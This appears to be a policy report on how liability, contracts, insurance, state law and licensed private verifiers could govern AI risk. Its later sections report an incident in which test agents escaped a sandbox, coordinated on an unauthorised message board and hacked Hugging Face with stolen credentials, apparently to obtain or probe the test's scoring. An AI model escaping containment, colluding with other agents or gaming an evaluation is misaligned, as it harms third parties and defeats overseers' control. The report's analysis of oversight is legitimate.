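The networks did better with a simpler rule. From October 2015, if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at an American shop that could not read chips, the shop or its bank usually paid for the fraud, instead of the bank that issued the card. The rule needed no assessor, because anyone could see whether a shop had a chip reader. By March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87 per cent at shops that had upgraded to chip readers, according to Visa, though some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent.

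Insurance did not always cover what firms owed under these contracts. After thieves stole card numbers from the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, Mastercard charged the chain's bank about $1.9 million, and the bank passed the bill on to P.F. Chang's. The chain had cyber insurance, but in 2016 a federal court in Arizona ruled that the policy excluded debts it had taken on by contract. A firm that signs a generous indemnity for an AI supplier could also find that its insurance excludes what it owes.

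Nevada later wrote PCI DSS into state law, giving this private rule some legal force, but contracts alone had already made thousands of companies spend money on security for years. The card networks could impose the standard because a shop can hardly do without accepting cards. This case supports the strong version of the forecast better than most of the insurance cases do, although neither insurers nor victims' lawsuits were the main cause of the spending.

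### What AI developers promise and demand

The sellers of the most capable AI models write most of the contract terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side owes the other more than the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for lost profits or lost data. OpenAI uses the same 12-month cap but lifts it for deliberate misconduct or gross negligence (extreme carelessness). These exceptions also appear in OpenAI's terms dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Cohere has a 12-month cap too.

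Such limits are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, counts clauses of this broad type on 281 of 343 platforms, including the retailer Target's. AI vendors protect themselves more often than they protect their customers. TermScout, which rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 88 per cent of the AI vendors it studied capped their own liability, while only 38 per cent capped the customer's.

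Copyright is the main exception. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to pay, without a cap, if someone sues a business customer because the model's output infringed a copyright. Microsoft made a similar promise in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed by the end of that year. Developers will evidently accept a large risk when customers care about it and rivals offer to take it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) remove this protection if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters or safety features. A business worried about copyright therefore has a strong financial reason to keep the filters on. Neither company's standard terms offer a similar bargain for cases where an agent deletes records or sends money to the wrong person.

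Developers' contracts also require customers to follow usage policies, which include safety rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment without human review. The developer writes the rules, can change them, and may cut off a customer that breaks them. Anthropic can also ask customers for information to verify how they are using its models.

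A developer is well placed to enforce these rules because customers' requests run through the developer's computers. But it earns money from each request, so it may be slow to suspend a large customer. It also can't always tell from a request how the customer will use the model's output. If a lender asks a model to score a loan application, the developer may not know whether a person reads the score before the lender refuses the loan.

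Other duties are vaguer. Anthropic's customers must decide where human review is appropriate and warn their users that the model may state falsehoods. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Such a clause helps settle who pays after an accident, but it lacks the detail that PCI DSS gives shops, so an engineer could not build a safeguard from it.

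### Who bears a $10 million loss

Suppose a payroll company pays an AI developer $200,000 a year for a model and uses it to build an agent that pays its clients' staff. One month the agent sends $10 million to the wrong accounts, and nobody can recover it. The payroll company has promised to reimburse its clients for any such loss. The table compares this accident with other ways $10 million could be at stake under the developers' standard terms.

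| Cause of the $10 million loss | Developer pays | Payroll company pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an ordinary mistake | $200,000 at most | At least $9.8 million |
| The developer was grossly negligent (OpenAI's terms) | Up to $10 million | Whatever is left |
| An author wins a copyright suit over the model's output | $10 million | Nothing, if it kept to the terms |
| The company breaks the usage policy and victims sue the developer | Nothing, if the company can pay | $10 million |

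In the first row, the developer may owe less than $200,000 because the terms exclude indirect losses. If the payroll company has $5 million of insurance that covers the mistake, its own share falls to about $4.8 million. A client could sue the developer instead, but OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover claims related to the applications they build, so the payroll company might still have to pay.

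The payroll company could also have capped its own liability to clients at one year's fees. If the affected clients pay it $1 million a year in total, they would bear $9 million of the loss, the payroll company at least $800,000, and the developer still no more than $200,000.

The cap also weakens the developer's reason to improve the model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a loss like this one. A better model that halved the chance would spare an average of five customers a year and prevent $50 million of harm, but would save the developer only $1 million in payments. Even if each of those customers would otherwise have left for five years, keeping them would add only $5 million in sales. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to spend, say, $20 million a year on the improvement unless it also feared wider bad publicity.

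There is a reasonable case for some limit. The developer did not decide to let the agent pay salaries without human approval. Covering the whole risk would cost an average of $100,000 a year per customer, half the price of the model, and a customer that uses the model only to draft emails would not want to pay that. The cap gives the payroll company a strong reason to add an approval step. A higher cap would do more good for faults in the model itself, which the payroll company can't fix.

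### What buyers now ask for

Some buyers are resisting suppliers' terms. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* advises banks, insurers and investment firms to consider stronger liability terms where suppliers use AI. Such suppliers provided a third of the AI uses counted in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Legal Futures' *AI risk* (2026) warns law firms against treating an AI system like document storage when they choose a vendor. Law firms earn fees from negotiating contracts, so their advice is better evidence of what buyers could ask for than of what they get.

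Developers already give customers some evidence of their security. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over several months. OpenAI will provide its latest security audit once a year on request. These reports can reassure a hospital about the security of its data, but they do not measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice. AIUC-1 comes closer because it includes tests of how an agent behaves.

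Public bodies buy enough to set their own terms. In March 2025 a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI contracts. The full version is for high-risk systems and requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, much as the AI Act does. A city that uses the clauses can demand these safeguards now, before the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers have to negotiate liability separately.

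In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to put minimum risk-management practices into contracts for high-impact AI. The government is using its buying power instead of a general law, so a company that doesn't want the work can ignore the terms.

British public buyers have had less help. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation on buying AI and found no workable definition of fairness, according to Trowers & Hamlins. Without one, a council would struggle to hold a supplier to a fairness standard. Mondaq's *Procuring trust* suggests more concrete demands, such as security assurance, notice of incidents and a clear statement of who is liable for the AI's errors.

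### Buyers who cannot negotiate

A small business that needs a leading AI model has little choice but to accept the vendor's terms, much as a shop has to accept the card networks' terms. *Risky Business*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's December 2025 study of AI liability in Britain, examines how contracts shift risk to smaller firms, with OpenAI's 12-month liability cap as its main example. According to CSIS's summary of the study, British law usually treats AI as a service or digital content rather than a product, so an injured person has to prove negligence, and in practice who pays depends on vendors' contracts.

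English law does little to correct this. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that companies may divide the risk by contract as they like, and that without a contract, a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model usually will not be liable if the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A small firm that puts such a model to a new use may therefore have to compensate its customers in full and recover almost nothing from the developer.

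*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and are worse placed to spot risks. It calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee is right about hidden faults in a model but less so about careless use.

Courts can sometimes strike out an unfair term. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business that relies on its own standard terms may have to show that a limit on its liability is reasonable. But Anthropic's terms put British customers under Irish law, so those customers may not be able to use the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI also send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers and their insurers learn little about what went wrong or who paid.

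Developers' terms also constrain larger buyers. Pinsent Masons reports that negotiations take longer when a bank's supplier is itself bound by a frontier developer's terms. The supplier can promise the bank more than the developer has promised it, but the supplier then bears the extra risk. Three developers hold most of the market, so switching may not bring better terms. Big buyers would have more influence if they all demanded the same safeguards, as the card networks did when they merged their rules.

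Even a well-negotiated contract does not help people outside it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies had no contract, according to CSIS. Hugging Face could not point to a promised safeguard or demand an audit. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the AI community's defences, but OpenAI had not agreed to either when CSIS published its report.

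## Government enforcement and state-licensed private checking

Hugging Face could only ask OpenAI for the agents' logs, because the two companies had no contract. Governments can demand information, fine a developer or keep its models off the market. The table shows how far European and state authorities had used these powers by early December 2026.

| Rule | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Action so far |
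|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document each model and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Formal requests for information since August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | The same | None, because the rules start in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No announced penalty |
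| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, because it starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, because it starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Europe's new powers

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and fine developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model in Europe. Fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of turnover, compared with 7 per cent for banned uses of AI. For Anthropic,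 3 per cent would be about $1.4 billion if it kept up its recent revenue of $11.5 billion a quarter for a year.

So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

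The Office is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, look even less ready. Gao (2026) reported in a Chinese news article, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

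Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Office's powers began twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, so it could not yet have fined anyone for staying silent, and the next incident will be a fairer test of its enforcement.

### State laws that rely on disclosure

California came close to making liability its main tool with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then based SB 53 on transparency instead. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill also lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift in bills in New York and Michigan. The states that have acted on frontier AI have mostly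 required developers to publish information. This counts against the conditional version of the forecast, which needs legislatures to say who is liable.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then makes that framework binding. In May, OpenAI promised to rate every new model from one to three on four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the industry, says OpenAI has since released models without publishing any of these ratings, and alleges at least three breaches of the law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework that does not cover loss of control.

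Three breaches would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The law also gives a developer a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to break than a detailed one. But someone suing for negligence could cite a published promise as evidence that the developer itself thought the precaution necessary.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which Wiener now calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The break-in probably fell outside the law because these laws define an incident narrowly. Illinois's version, which closely follows California's, counts losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially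 higher risk of catastrophe. After the break-in, OpenAI, which had once opposed the California law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an outside audit every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, add that the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Few firms have both that expertise and auditing experience.

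The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the Act, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework. A developer could therefore pass with a weak framework and a dangerous model. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so victims cannot sue under it. The maximum penalty of $3 million is about 35 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

These laws could still become a national standard. OpenAI has endorsed the approach the three states share, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws or try to override them.

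### What Washington has done

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require a licence. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which CSIS identifies as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

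This is the most forceful action anyone has taken against a frontier developer. No insurer or private plaintiff has made one withdraw its leading models, even for 19 days. But it was a poor way to set a safety rule, because other developers cannot easily tell what they must do to avoid the same treatment. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. CSIS's complaint that insurers regulate by withdrawal also applies to the government here.

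Congress could replace this with published rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they add:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers.
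- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The last of these would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which could presumably claim its losses from the developer even without a contract between them. The draft would expand both liability and direct enforcement, which makes the two sides of the forecast hard to separate. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

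### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of how well OpenAI's experimental models could hack. The agents were supposed to be in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring it.

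The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replies that every major lab faces the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

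The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, as does the November suit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits. Bonta can bring an unfair competition claim more easily than the nonprofits can, because an attorney general does not need to have lost money or property to bring one.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI admits it lost control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000. The court could instead count misleading statements to the public, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for about 240,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged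 violations.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. For example, a judge could require properly isolated test environments and constant monitoring, and penalize OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. That would be a specific safety rule backed by the state, but it would bind only OpenAI, and no judge has ruled on the request yet.

The investigation has already produced information that insurers would like to have. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control before it told the attorney general's office about more than 80. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public material and redacted letters, and refused to give details of every incident.

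Other states are using liability law as an enforcement tool. Florida's June suit against OpenAI, described by PPC Land (2026), combines negligence and strict liability with consumer protection law and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. A forecast that lawsuits will set the rules could therefore prove correct even if public officials bring the suits and insurers play almost no part.

### How state-licensed checking would work

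Private verifiers could do much of the technical work that a small agency cannot. The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which. Supporters now usually call such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO.

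Suppose a state decides that no model may give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. A verifier would turn this into a standard by choosing which questions to ask the model, how many experts should try to defeat its safeguards and what counts as a pass. The developer would pay the verifier to run the tests. The state would check the verifier's work and withdraw its licence if it passed dangerous models. A rival verifier with a cheaper or more accurate test could win customers, and verifiers could update their tests without waiting for the legislature to change the law. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom discuss how this competition could improve standards.

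In 2025 Ball proposed a version in which certification is voluntary and certified companies are protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from such protection. Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation.

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | What a certificate brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Compliance with the law | Proposed in 2019 |
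| Ball | No | Protection from suits over customers' misuse | Proposed in 2025 |
| California's SB 813 | No | Protection from liability suits | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Help in court, but not full protection | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, if among the largest | Compliance with the law | Before Congress |

Connecticut has gone furthest toward state-approved private checking. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Ohio has a bill (HB 628) on licensed verifiers, and Virginia has told a state commission to study them.

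Protection from lawsuits is the most disputed part. Ball argues that a certified developer has already met a higher standard of care than the law demands. If the verifier is right, victims lose little, because a careful developer would usually owe them nothing under negligence law. The protection mainly spares the developer from a jury's mistakes. But if the verifier is too lenient, people lose claims they should have won. The protection would apply even when a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help, because that counts as misuse by a customer. Trout thinks liability matters most for this kind of harm, a rare disaster that hurts outsiders. Connecticut's compromise is safer because a victim can still try to show that the certificate was wrong.

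### Whether developers would choose lenient checkers

Developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, and the Institute for Law & AI objects that this rewards low standards. Suppose a developer's model causes an average of $40 million of harm a year, and the developer expects to pay $10 million of it in court. A certificate from any licensed verifier would remove that $10 million liability. A strict verifier requires $8 million of safeguards, which cut the harm to $15 million, while a lenient one requires $1 million of safeguards, which cut it only to $38 million. Society is $16 million better off with the strict verifier, but the developer saves $7 million by choosing the lenient one.

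There is good evidence that who pays checkers affects what they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there hired their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for soot and dust. Independent rechecks found that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

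Illinois has adopted only part of this. It bars auditors from being paid based on their results, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire another auditor the next year. AI audits would also be harder to recheck than chimney audits, since experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety.

The Institute for Law & AI would rather make developers buy insurance, since insurers pay for their own mistakes. In the example, if the law made the developer liable for all the harm and its insurer charged a fair premium, strict safeguards would cost the developer $23 million ($8 million plus a $15 million premium). Lenient ones would cost $39 million ($1 million plus a $38 million premium), so the developer would choose the strict ones.

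If victims can recover only a quarter of their losses, as at the start of the example, the lenient safeguards become cheaper, at $10.5 million including the premium, compared with $11.75 million for the strict ones. Compulsory insurance therefore fixes the conflict of interest only where liability is strong, and only up to the policy limit. Developers could also look for an undemanding insurer, although a fair premium would be higher to reflect the extra risk.

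Fathom answers that verifiers would be fully independent of industry and overseen by government. The threat of losing a licence should deter a verifier from passing bad models. That threat is strong when failures are common and visible, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might collect fees for decades before one happened. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom proposes making checking compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms, and concedes that competition between verifiers suits the voluntary part better.

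Verifiers and insurers can work together. CSIS wants licensed verifiers because insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety from a mediocre one, and describes the FRONTIER Act's verifiers as a step towards insuring such companies. The conflict of interest would shrink if the insurer, rather than the developer, chose the verifier, because a lenient verifier would leave the insurer misinformed about the risk it was covering.

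### Whether private checking weakens public capacity

Schwarcz and Wolff worry that governments will put off their own work if they expect private bodies to do it. They argue that mandatory reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier, and benefited insurers too, if American regulators had not assumed that insurers and other companies would collect the data.

CSIS reads the same history the other way. Congress debated cybersecurity laws from the mid-1990s but passed only narrow ones, so insurers filled the gap. Both accounts fit the dates, but neither shows what Congress would have done without cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff have a stronger argument about the harm of waiting, because data that nobody collected in 2005 cannot be recovered now.

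Private checks can also lead to public rules, as they did with boilers and electrical wiring. SB 53 has a similar purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as gathering evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with disclosure, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But lawmakers can use this evidence to write better rules only if someone in government can judge it.

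Such people are scarce, and both state governments and AI companies want them. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has gone to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the project, has gone to OpenAI. A market in private verifiers would add employers competing for the same experts, probably at higher salaries than a state can pay.

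A state that licenses verifiers needs some experts of its own to tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, but they would not need to repeat every test. If five developers each released four major models a year, an agency that retested two of the twenty at random would give every verifier a reason to be careful. Illinois can already charge large developers for the cost of running its law, so developers could pay for these spot checks if the legislature added them before the audits begin in 2028.
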